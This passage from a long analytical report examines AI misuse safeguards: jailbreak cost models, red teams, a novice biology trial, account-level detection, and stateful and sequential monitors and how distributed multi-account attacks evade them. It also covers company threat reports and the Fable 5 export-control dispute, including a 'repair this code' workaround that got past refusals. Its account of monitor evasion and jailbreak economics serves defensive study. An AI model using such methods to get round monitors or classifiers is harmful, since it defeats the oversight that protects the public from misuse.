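where *p*(*t*) is the chance that a project has succeeded after time *t*. The integral takes every length of time an attacker might spend, multiplies the chance of success by the share of attackers who spend that long, and adds up the results. The company calculates *R* for a world without its model and again for a world with the guarded model. The difference is the risk that the model adds, and the company does not release it if this is above a limit set in advance.

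In another invented example, ten people a year start a project, and anyone who keeps going to the end has a 5% chance of success.

| Help available | Days needed to finish | People who last that long | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Guarded model | 60 | 3 | 0.15 |
| Unguarded model | 20 | 8 | 0.40 |

The unguarded model adds 0.35 successes a year and the guarded one adds 0.10, so the safeguard removes about 70% of the added risk. If five people rather than three would persist for 60 days, the guarded model would add 0.20 successes a year, twice as many, with the same safeguard. A red team can measure the 40 days that the safeguard adds, but the estimate depends just as much on how many would-be mass murderers would persist for 60 days, which nobody can measure.

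Clymer and colleagues would keep the red team working after release, with permission to search the internet and buy jailbreaks as an attacker would. If its results showed that the risk was on course to pass the limit, the company would have a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. To see whether a month is short enough, they simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly appears and never gets fixed. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to pass the limit, because people who had just obtained the jailbreak still had to finish their projects. A month would be far too long if attackers could use the jailbreak to get a working hacking tool the same afternoon, and they leave such fast-moving threats as an open problem.

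They list six assumptions behind the model and say that some are false, although a developer could choose cautious numbers. One assumption is that the number of attempts per year is fixed. A widely reported jailbreak could instead attract people who would never have tried. If twenty people start projects in the example instead of ten, every figure in the last column doubles. Their simulation makes the same assumption even on the day a new jailbreak appears, when it is least likely to hold.

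Another assumption is that attackers put the same requests to a guarded model as to an unguarded one, in the same order, and spend longer on each. In practice, they would look for ways to avoid the hard ones. Clymer and colleagues partly allow for this by letting the red team start with whichever requests are easiest. But an attacker can also get answers to the easy requests from the guarded model and the rest from a textbook or a less careful company, so the attack takes less effort than one would estimate from the red team's hours.

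They also assume that attempts are independent. This matters less than it seems, because clustering doesn't change the average number of successes. Sharing a jailbreak matters because it lowers the cost for everyone who gets it, and the red team's record reflects that lower cost only if its members can find or buy the same jailbreak.

The model also assumes that AI affects the risk only by changing how long a project takes. Some people will be too afraid of a police report to try a jailbreak, so the model overstates the risk they pose. But AI might also help a successful attacker kill more people, and the model would then understate the risk because *D* has no term for that.

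The red team has to be at least as good as the attackers it stands in for. Clymer and colleagues propose hiring people with a record of breaking safeguards, paying them large sums for success and making sure they own no shares in the company. They ask for a team that is more competent than novices on average, but the best novice may matter more than the average one. If ten thousand people try and one is brilliant, that person's jailbreak may reach the others. They also propose opening the red team to bounty participants, which is a sensible way to address this problem.

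They call the model a "toy model" with very uncertain inputs. Its absolute numbers deserve little trust, but it is useful for comparing two safeguards because the same guesses about attackers go into both results. A company that uses it also has to write those guesses down, so outsiders can dispute them, whereas a figure such as "300 hours" on its own leaves them out.

### How much a novice gains from a model

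Safeguards can reduce the harm novices do only if an unguarded model would help them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best public evidence on whether it would, from a trial in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them five tasks that imitate the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. Participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in up to 39 four-hour sessions. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

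Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). More AI users succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but chance could explain the difference. Among those who attended nearly every session, the gap was slightly larger and statistically significant.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but so few people finished that the main comparison had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore combined all five tasks in one statistical model after the fact, and estimated that AI made people 1.32 times as likely to complete the core tasks, with a 95% range from 0.69 to 2.35. AI users also got further before failing and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

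These estimates limit how much a safeguard could have achieved. If 1.32 is right, taking the models away completely would have prevented about a quarter of the successes among people who had them, with a range from none to just under 60%. A safeguard that only slows people down would have prevented fewer. Both effects are far smaller than the 36,000-fold reduction in Anthropic's 50-step illustration.

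The models were least useful where they had to be exactly right. For assembling DNA, they often gave wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and novices couldn't tell. People who used AI more did no better than those who used it less. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because it is easier to learn a manual skill by watching someone do it. These results are compatible with the better written plans in Anthropic's smaller 2025 trial, since writing a good plan is easier than carrying it out.

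The tasks were easier than a real attack in some ways. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and they did separate exercises, some of them simplified. A real attacker would first have to acquire the laboratory and materials without attracting attention, although AI might help with that too. The setting also made AI look less useful, because participants had only four hours of training in how to use it and could not consult it outside the sessions. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, and the models they tested are now more than a year old.

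Companies rate their newer models as more dangerous. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique, notes that Anthropic treats several of its models as able to significantly help people with a basic technical background make known chemical or biological weapons. This is partly a precaution, because in 2025 Anthropic applied the same safeguards to models for which it could not rule out such help. Ratings vary, however. Anthropic judged that the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 would be of limited benefit to people who otherwise lack the ability, though it was unsure. Google said it had not reached a critical threshold by July, but Google and Anthropic use different thresholds and tests.

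The assessments of stronger attackers are more worrying. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross the company's higher threshold, which covers help with new weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic made these judgements about its own product. The critique of the Mythos 5.1 assessment recommends that Anthropic run more tests with human participants, develop new tests with outsiders and commission independent risk assessments.

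If Anthropic is right about Mythos 5, Clymer and colleagues' safety case no longer covers a model like it. Their argument requires experts to confirm that the model adds serious risk only by helping novices, and a red team that matches novices can't represent a state laboratory. Raising attacker cost also becomes less useful as models get better at helping experts. A team of specialists can recognise a wrong answer and use a right one immediately, so it may gain more from each answer than the participants in the trial did, and it has the resources to cover almost any likely cost of a jailbreak. A company has a better chance of stopping such a team by detecting its misuse and closing its accounts.

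### Switching to another model

An attacker compares prices across companies as well as across jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues put the price of a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 outside biology at no more than about $200, so an attacker who can use that model has no reason to spend thousands of dollars jailbreaking Claude Fable 5 unless its answers are much better. In biology, their random search broke none of the four models. Switching between those models would therefore help someone trying to build a bomb more than someone trying to make a virus.

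How much a safeguard achieves then depends on the attackers' best alternative. Suppose the ten invented attackers from the safety case can also get a less capable model that has no effective safeguards and lets them finish in 30 days. They would have no reason to spend 60 days with the guarded model. Six of them would last 30 days, for 0.30 expected successes a year. If the better model had no safeguard, the attackers would use it instead, need only 20 days and have 0.40 expected successes a year. The safeguard therefore prevents 0.10 successes a year, rather than the 0.25 it would prevent if they had no alternative. If the alternative improves until it also takes 20 days, the safeguard prevents none.

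Google's framework applies this reasoning to decisions about whether a model is safe enough to release. If another company offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, Google expects its own release to add little risk. This is correct for a single decision, but if two companies reason this way, each can cite the other's weak safeguards to justify its own. Google partly recognises this problem, and writes that some safeguards protect society only if all the relevant companies adopt similar ones.

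OpenAI and Anthropic measure danger in ways that leave less room for this argument. OpenAI's threshold compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and in 2025 Anthropic compared its models with the tools available in 2023. A competitor's careless release therefore doesn't make their own models rate as less dangerous. But it does change what their safeguards achieve, and Anthropic says this is why it no longer promises to take the strictest measures regardless of what others do.

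Downloadable models are the hardest case. Someone who runs a copy on their own or a rented machine can remove its refusals and run it without any classifier. In the cost model, *F* and *s* both fall close to zero. The developer has no accounts to ban and no record of what the user asked.

The developer can still try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, either by filtering it from the training data or by making the trained model forget it (unlearning). Clymer and colleagues describe unlearning as fragile. They consider it an open question how well filtering works, partly because much dangerous knowledge also has harmless uses.

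Filtering could have only a limited benefit. Suppose a developer removes material on cyberattacks from a new model's training data, and this lowers the model's score on a hacking test from 90% to 80%. The new model still scores twice as high as the developer's previous model, which scored 40%.

The filtering doubled the share of the test that the model fails, from 10% to 20%. But the model kept four-fifths of its improvement over its predecessor, so an attacker who downloads it still gets a far better hacking assistant than before. Some of the remaining score may come from general programming skill, which the developer could not remove without making the model worse for everyone else.

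The knowledge that filtering removes is hardest to replace for people who never had it. A criminal group with its own specialists can supply the missing knowledge in its prompts, or collect hacking material and train its copy of the model further. Someone without that expertise may not even know what is missing, and a jailbreak can't help them because the model doesn't have the knowledge either.

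## What can account-level detection add?

A classifier judges one exchange, or at most one conversation. The company that runs the model can also see what else the account has asked and which other accounts behave like it. Account-level detection uses this information to find and remove misusers.

### From a log to a ban

Account-level detection begins with logging prompts and answers together with the account they belong to. Automated systems then flag the suspicious ones. Some flags come from the classifiers that block requests, so a blocked attempt is also a lead for finding misusers. Larger models can then review the material offline, after the user has received an answer or a refusal. In 2025 Anthropic planned to check how well this works on its bug bounty, where it knows the users are trying to get past the defences.

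If a pattern looks serious, human investigators take over. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* says that the company's investigators establish what the user was doing and, where the evidence allows, who is behind it. They ban the accounts, use the findings to improve the classifiers, and sometimes inform governments and other companies. Some cases start with a tip, such as one from the research project All Eyes on Wagner that pointed Anthropic to a Russian-run propaganda operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic.

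One case from May 2026 went through every step. Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and escape the immune system. Anthropic investigated further because the work was to take place at a military institute. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude in countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts and told governments and the other AI companies affected, but the platform's operator returned within days.

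Detection is most useful when each request is harmless by itself. A procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to find suppliers, ask for quotes and draft tender documents, and briefings to the manager's director described the aim as getting around European trade controls. Anthropic says such cases are hard to spot because each request looks mundane. A stricter classifier would not have helped, because it would have had to block ordinary purchasing work too.

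### Thirty days of data

A company can't find patterns across conversations it has deleted. Many business customers had zero-data-retention contracts, under which Anthropic's software checked each exchange and then discarded it. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began keeping all prompts and answers on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* pointed out that the rule overrode existing contracts and that customers could not opt out. Ordinary subscribers noticed no change, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

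Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks "only become visible across multiple requests", such as hundreds of variations on one prompt or a long espionage campaign. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers can open them, for instance after an automated flag. Each time they do, the access is recorded in a log they can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

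These rules make it unlikely that staff will read conversations out of curiosity, but stored data can still leak or end up in court. Banks, law firms and drug companies also have their own rules about who may see confidential material. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* acknowledges that many firms, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models that came with data retention. These firms need new contracts and must notify all their clients each time another company holds their data.

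OpenAI offered these firms an alternative. In August, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI was testing software that looks for misuse across related interactions while the customer keeps the data or holds the encryption keys. OpenAI would receive a narrow safety signal without seeing the text. Two weeks later, Anthropic dropped its requirement after customers pushed back, as Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Under its new system, customers can keep the logs in their own cloud storage. Anthropic's software scans them and sends any alert to the customer, with no review by Anthropic's staff. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that the customer now has to find people to handle the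 alerts.

The system was still being introduced in November. Until it is ready, eligible firms can use Fable 5 and its successors without any data retention, although Anthropic's *Covered Models* says the live classifiers still check all their traffic.

Sending alerts to the customer should work well when someone has stolen a bank's access key, because the bank wants to know about the theft. But if the customer is the misuser, the alert goes to the culprit. Anthropic reduces this risk by offering the arrangement only to organisations it considers eligible. An approved organisation may still have customers of its own. After the bans in the chikungunya case, the platform's users kept reaching Claude through partners with zero data retention.

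Thirty days is also short compared with the projects that worry Anthropic most, which last weeks or months. If someone asks 40 questions over three months, any 30-day window contains about 13 of them. The older ones are kept only if they looked suspicious at the time.

### What repeated attempts cost an attacker

Suppose an attacker needs 40 usable answers, only one attempt in 25 produces one, and each attempt carries a 1% chance that the company closes the account. The attacker would need about 1,000 attempts and would lose about ten accounts. The chance of finishing on the first account is 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or about one in 23,000.

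How much this hurts depends on what a new account costs. If *N* is the number of attempts, *c* the price of each, *b* the chance of a ban and *A* the cost of replacing an account, the attacker pays roughly

cost = *N* × (*c* + *b* × *A*)

With invented prices of five cents per attempt and $50 per account, the 1,000 attempts cost $50 in fees and $500 in lost accounts. The risk of a ban therefore makes the attack eleven times as expensive. If identity checks stop the attacker from getting a second account, the attack ends after 100 attempts on average, and the attacker gets about four of the 40 answers.

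Someone who already has a working jailbreak needs only 40 attempts and, at the same 1% risk per attempt, has a 67% chance of finishing on the first account. The true chance is probably higher, because a working jailbreak produces no blocked prompts. If each successful attempt carries a 0.1% risk, the chance rises to 96%.

Account-level detection hinders automated searches for jailbreaks the most and people who copy a jailbreak someone else has found the least. If a classifier doubles the number of failed attempts, the attacker also loses roughly twice as many accounts.

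All this assumes the ban comes quickly. Participants in Anthropic's bounty averaged one attempt every 32 seconds, and at that pace 1,000 attempts take about nine hours. If reviewers read the flags the next morning, the search will be over before they close any accounts. To stop a fast search, the company has to let software suspend accounts without human review, which is risky if the software is often wrong.

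### A hundred misusers among ten million accounts

When misusers are rare, even a very accurate detector flags mostly harmless users. Suppose 100 of a company's 10 million accounts belong to misusers, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 90 misusers and about 10,000 harmless users, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. Automatically suspending every flagged account would shut out about 111 harmless users for each misuser. Having people review the accounts instead, at half an hour each, would take about 5,000 hours.

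A second, stronger model makes the list short enough for people to check. Suppose it also flags 90% of the misusers it sees and clears 99% of the harmless users. That leaves 81 misusers and about 100 harmless users, who would take roughly 90 hours to check. The second model misses nine misusers that the first one caught. The calculation also assumes that the two models make unrelated mistakes. If the first model wrongly flags a virologist, the second often will too, so the real list would contain more harmless people.

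The problem remains even when the search covers only a suspicious group. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity that it had linked to state institutions it regards as adversarial. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A few had notable potential for both good and harm, and judging those required people who understood the biology.

Some misusers also look harmless most of the time. A freelance team in Russia used Claude to write software for armed drones, but it used eight of its nine accounts only for ordinary freelance work. A detector that averaged over the whole team's activity could easily have missed the drone work.

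The number of bans alone can't show how well a company handles these problems. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. To judge the detector, outsiders would also need to know how many accounts it flagged and how many misusers it missed, and even the company can't know how many it missed.

### Two tests of monitoring software

An attacker can divide a task among several accounts so that no single account looks alarming. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built an attack of this kind for hacking tasks in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (May 2026). A standard monitor, which checks one conversation at a time, caught it only a fifth as often as it caught earlier attacks. On its own, an open-weight model could solve none of the hardest tasks, but it solved 37% to 40% of them when it could delegate parts of the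 work to GPT-5.2.

Their defence is a "stateful" monitor, meaning one that remembers earlier requests from all users. A standard monitor first gives each new request a suspicion score between 0 and 1. Another model turns the request and its context into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. The system then looks for the existing group of requests that is most like the new one:

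*j*\* = arg max<sub>*j*</sub> ⟨*e*, *c*<sub>*j*</sub>⟩

Here *e* is the embedding of the new request, *c*<sub>*j*</sub> is the centre of group *j*, and the brackets stand for a measure of similarity. If no group is similar enough, the request starts a new one. Comparing each new request with the centres takes far less computation than comparing it with every earlier request.

Most requests get no further checks, so about 99% of the traffic is barely delayed. If a request looks suspicious, or if the highest scores in its group add up to more than a set threshold, a language model reviews the most suspicious requests in the group together and decides whether to refuse the new one. Several mildly suspicious requests from different accounts can therefore trigger a review that none would have triggered alone.

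Brown and colleagues hid their attacks among harmless conversations and compared the two monitors:

| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attack campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The stateful monitor did better at both levels of traffic and intervened sooner. Attackers got through about 25 harmful steps at the slow end of the range, compared with 37 under the standard monitor, when missed attacks are counted at their full length. Twenty-five steps may still be enough to break into something. The table also counts a campaign as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its requests, however late.

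The false positives would be a bigger obstacle in practice. On a service with 10 million harmless conversations a day, refusing 1.47% of them would block 147,000. Anthropic's finished classifiers refuse 0.05% of live queries. The monitor's advantage also shrinks as harmless traffic grows, and even the harder test had one attack conversation for every 100 harmless ones, far more than a real service would have. The traffic was simulated, mostly from records of programming work, where a policy against hacking is especially likely to flag innocent people. A company could use the monitor to choose accounts for review instead of refusing requests, which would make each mistake much less harmful.

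For two months, six people with full knowledge of the monitor tried to beat it, using 1,159 user identities. They found weaknesses, which Brown and colleagues used to improve it. They also found that it helps against ordinary jailbreaks, which its designers hadn't expected. People who look for jailbreaks reuse variations of the same attack even after they switch accounts, and the monitor refused more of their requests as related activity built up. In the earlier calculation, a banned attacker started again with the same 1% risk per attempt, but with a monitor like this one, the risk would rise with every attempt, whichever account it came from. Brown and colleagues say that an attacker who works hard at disguising the tasks can still partly succeed against the improved version.

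A much worse result came from an audit in August 2026. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested a sequential monitor, which follows a single conversation and adds up signs of harm from one message to the next. After message *i*, the running total is

*G*<sub>*i*</sub> = max(0, *G*<sub>*i*−1</sub> + *l*<sub>*i*</sub>)

where *l*<sub>*i*</sub> is positive if the message looks more like part of an attack than like ordinary use, and negative otherwise. The monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. In 6,000 conversations with open-weight models, 2,526 ended in a successful jailbreak. The monitor stayed silent in 2,220 of these, or 87.9%. It raised alarms in 15.1% of the conversations that did not end in a jailbreak, which is more often than in those that did.

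The method failed because each message looked innocent, so there was no suspicion to add up. Earlier researchers had reported a 93% success rate for this type of monitor, but on attacks whose individual parts looked more suspicious. The audit may underrate the method. The original work did not specify a rule for adding up scores, so Pratap and colleagues had to choose one. They also pooled results from two ways of scoring messages, one of which only looked for keywords.

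The two studies' detection rates can't be compared directly. The audited monitor was tested on four-message conversations with locally run models and had no accounts to track, while Brown and colleagues' monitor could draw on thousands of conversations. The audit also counted an alarm as false whenever the model had not complied. Since the conversations were attack attempts, some of those alarms probably caught failed attacks, which a company would want to know about. But if a monitor did flag 15% of harmless conversations, tracking whole accounts would not solve the problem, because more than 99% of innocent users would have at least one alarm after 40 conversations.

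### What companies caught, and how late

Threat reports, in which companies describe the misuse they have found, show how detection works outside tests. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that a group it suspected of working for a state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to attack about thirty targets. According to Brown and colleagues, the attackers split the operation into tasks that looked like innocent security work. Anthropic recognised the campaign afterwards by combining evidence from separate sessions.

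Anthropic's report of September 2026 covers the period from December 2025 to August 2026. These are some of the operations it describes:

| Operation | What Anthropic reports about its length or size | What happened before Anthropic stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage linked to the Russian state | More than 20 organisations targeted | Theft of over 300,000 national identity records and mail from at least eight organisations |
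| Associates of the extortion group ShinyHunters | One stolen key in use for about three weeks | Theft of more than a terabyte of data from one technology company |
| One French-speaking political hacker | A month on stolen keys | Access to the internal systems of at least 14 of 42 targets |
| Chinese-speaking hackers, two of them undergraduates | About 50 organisations targeted | Theft of student and citizen records, and discovery of unknown flaws in security software |
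| More than 20 dating apps with fake profiles | At least 25,000 people reached in two weeks | Conversations with AI characters presented as real people |
| Fake news sites run by a French advertising agency | At least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages | Publication, but hardly any genuine readers |

Detection came too late for the hackers' first victims. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, the attackers went from a single stolen password-like token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A ban three weeks later can only protect later victims. The Russian group used AI agents to automatically rewrite its malware whenever a security product recognised it, until it went undetected. A group that works this fast gains a lot from each extra day of access.

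Propaganda is easier to stop in time because its makers need an audience. Anthropic points out that social media companies usually see a propaganda operation only once it starts publishing, whereas an AI company can see people planning it. The fake news network drew almost no response from real people, but the dullness of its mass-produced articles may explain that as much as early detection does.

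In biology, the classifiers and the bans worked together. A researcher planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks before Anthropic discovered this work. The researcher had used only Anthropic's weakest models, because the classifiers on the stronger ones block this kind of work. Anthropic judged that those models had mostly helped with clerical tasks and study planning. It does not claim that the scientists in its biology cases meant any harm.

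In another biology case, a customer of an account reseller had the more capable Claude Opus 5 write a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in only about an hour. The classifiers allowed it because the proposal was about weakening a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen one. An hour is too short for a suspicious pattern to build up in the account's activity.

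All these accounts come from Anthropic, which chose them and describes them as its most notable cases, not typical ones. They show that detection catches some capable groups, including state-linked ones, but not what share it catches. The report also found no misuse of Fable or Mythos models, apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers. Better safeguards may explain this, but so may limited availability, since Fable 5 was released only in June and was withdrawn for part of the summer. Any misuse that nobody detected would also be missing from the report.

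According to CyberScoop, the report found that AI has removed the skill advantage state-sponsored hackers had over lone criminals. Anthropic can therefore no longer infer from a sophisticated attack that a government is behind it. It can still ban the account, but it has less idea whom to warn and whether the attacker has the means to return.

### Repairing the safeguard

A ban removes one account, but other people may have the same jailbreak. Once staff have seen how the jailbreak works, they can also retrain the classifiers on variations of it. Anthropic calls this rapid response.

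In the test described in the first section, retraining cut the success rate of attacks about twentyfold. Anthropic sorted about 16,000 prompts from its red-teaming by date, trained a classifier on variations of the older half and tested it on the newer half. Evaluating the new classifier took one to two hours and deploying it could take days, so most of the delay comes after retraining.

The two halves came from the same red-teaming exercise, and people tend to return to ideas that have worked for them. The test is therefore good evidence that a company can block variations on a known attack, but weaker evidence that it can block new kinds of attack. Anthropic expects some of those to need different defences. It also thought it could probably reduce the extra false positives by adding harmless biology questions to the training examples.

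When many people share a universal jailbreak, repairing the classifier is better than banning accounts, because the repair stops everyone who uses the jailbreak, including users the company hasn't noticed. If someone uses each narrow jailbreak only once, only a ban will stop them. Stored conversations are useful in both cases. With 30 days of logs, a company can run the repaired classifier over past traffic to find who used the jailbreak before it was blocked.

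But the company has to learn of the jailbreak first. A bounty won't uncover jailbreaks that people keep secret, so Anthropic also pays outside firms to search public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen keys. The firms look especially for keys belonging to customers allowed to use a model without the classifiers.

### Knowing who the user is

Anthropic checks customers by hand before it exempts them from the classifiers. In 2025 it said it examined whether a customer was a legitimate organisation and followed Anthropic's rules, and how well the customer protected its own systems. Anthropic has since required this kind of check for access to whole models. Mythos 5 and its two successors are available only to approved partners.

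The biology cases gave Anthropic another reason to vet people. In two of them, researchers used Claude to redesign toxins and venoms, and the classifiers hardly interfered. Anthropic explains that it built the classifiers to keep novices away from known weapons, but these users were experts working on new molecules that could become painkillers or poisons. It concludes that vetted programmes are "the only safe way" to offer the most advanced biological abilities. The argument holds for classifiers, because researchers developing a painkiller and researchers developing a poison can send identical prompts. It is less certain that vetting would do better. One of the two researchers belonged to a national research programme and would have had respectable credentials, so Anthropic would have had to judge the programme as well as the person.

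Identity checks also make bans more effective, because they make it harder for a banned user to open a new account. But one criminal group in Anthropic's report mass-produced accounts that passed identity checks on financial exchanges and online marketplaces. A group that can do this can easily replace a banned account.

Stolen accounts are worse, because the records point to the wrong person. The political hacker in the table used stolen keys, so the hacker's requests were mixed with those of the keys' owners. Banning such an account cuts off the victim, so the company has to work out which requests came from the thief and get the owner to replace the key. An unusual change in behaviour can reveal the theft, but only if the company knows the owner's normal use, which stored data helps to establish. Anthropic's new system for business customers looks specifically for signs of stolen keys.

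Resold accounts confuse the records differently, by mixing many people's activity. The account behind the orthopoxvirus application served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days, so no single person's pattern of use was visible. Banning a reseller stops all its customers at once, but each can go to another reseller. Such businesses also run thousands of fake accounts, so losing one more has little effect on any single customer.

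The more a company relies on vetting, the more attractive its approved customers become as targets. A Russian-speaking group attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, partly to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Anthropic says that every attempt to reach the model failed and that nobody broke into its own systems. But the group stole working keys from one AI company, whose only fault was protecting them badly.

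## How serious is a given jailbreak, and who decides?

When someone reports a jailbreak, the company has to decide how urgently to act, and a government may judge the danger differently. In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic disagreed about one report, and the public lost access to Claude Fable 5 for almost three weeks.

### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June, after about 1,000 hours of bounty testing. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, went only to partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work. In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on safeguards. Even so, Hall's firm, 0DIN, had its 11 old jailbreaks working within hours, and by 11 June others were publicly claiming to have broken the model.

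The report that led to the order came from researchers at Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and sells access to Claude through its cloud service. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its classifiers. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, which cites The Wall Street Journal, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then met White House officials and the Treasury secretary. The officials decided to restrict the model, and President Trump approved.

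Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies it as an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department tells a single company that it needs an export licence. Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including people who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Mayer Brown calls this use of export controls unprecedented.

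Two weeks later the department let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the letter of 26 June mentions a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on standards and releases, but gives no details. On 30 June the Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, withdrew the controls on both models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier.

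### What the Amazon researchers had found

Officials gave more than one reason for the order. In a 12 June letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick expressed fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, unnamed officials said that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities, and that Anthropic had dismissed the government's concerns. A source close to Anthropic replied that the first call had contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

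In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, gave the only detailed testimony on the record. He told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). He said such assessments were the job of CAISI, the department's AI testing centre.

These reasons call for different remedies. If the workaround gave access to the model's full abilities, Anthropic needed a better classifier. If the worry was foreign intelligence services, one reported jailbreak matters much less, because such services have the resources to find their own.

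Amazon has said very little. Its spokesperson told Fox Business that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it does not share details of those discussions. In mid-June, Kahn (2026) noted in *‘Fix this code’* that it was unclear why Amazon had tested Fable 5's safeguards.

Anthropic called the finding narrow. On 12 June, it said that a demonstration it had reviewed turned up a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. At the end of the month, it added that Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws. Anthropic had given the same task to eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight could do it.

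Katie Moussouris, a pioneer of bug bounties who sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, largely agreed with Anthropic. The company had shown her the report, and she told The Atlantic, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), that it was not paying her. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used some code with known flaws and some with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it, which requires finding the flaws first. Moussouris considered this the most valuable thing a model can do for defenders, not a jailbreak.

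About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. According to Kahn, the letter argued that models like Mythos 5 are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". The letter shows how much defenders valued the model, but it adds little evidence about the jailbreak because, according to Moussouris, her colleagues had not read the report.

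Anthropic's comparison with other models is the most specific evidence that either side has published, although Anthropic ran the tests itself. It shows that the flaws in the report were easy to find, but not that the technique works only on easy flaws. The researchers used flaws they already knew about, so we can't tell from their results whether Fable 5 would also have "repaired" flaws that only a model of its class can find. If it would have, the officials could be right about the technique and Anthropic right about the examples. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos 5, but a convincing test of that claim would need much harder code.

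The officials' claim has less support because they gave no examples. It also conflicts with Anthropic's account. Anthropic says CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". That judgement would be important coming from the government's own testers, but Anthropic is the only public source for it.

Much of the information outsiders would need to settle the dispute is not public. Amazon's report has apparently never been released, and Moussouris believed in June that she was the only outside expert who had read it. The government has not released its risk assessment, and the officials did not name the five other companies. It is also unclear what Anthropic promised in exchange for the partial return of Mythos 5.

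Politics may also have played a part. Senator Mark Warner, quoted by CyberScoop, questioned whether the order reflected objective security concerns or the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. Kahn cites an anonymous source in Axios who said that Anthropic's decision to consult Moussouris had worsened the dispute, because the administration considered her a "radical Democrat".

Critics also disagreed about the safeguards. The officials and 0DIN suggested that Anthropic had oversold them. The open letter said the safeguards were so aggressive that security professionals joked about them on launch day. Both complaints can be valid, because a classifier can refuse many harmless requests and still miss some harmful ones.

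### The safety margin

Anthropic's view that the jailbreak was minor depends on its safety margin, which is the set of probably harmless requests it blocks in case the classifiers make a mistake. A request has to look clearly safe to get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

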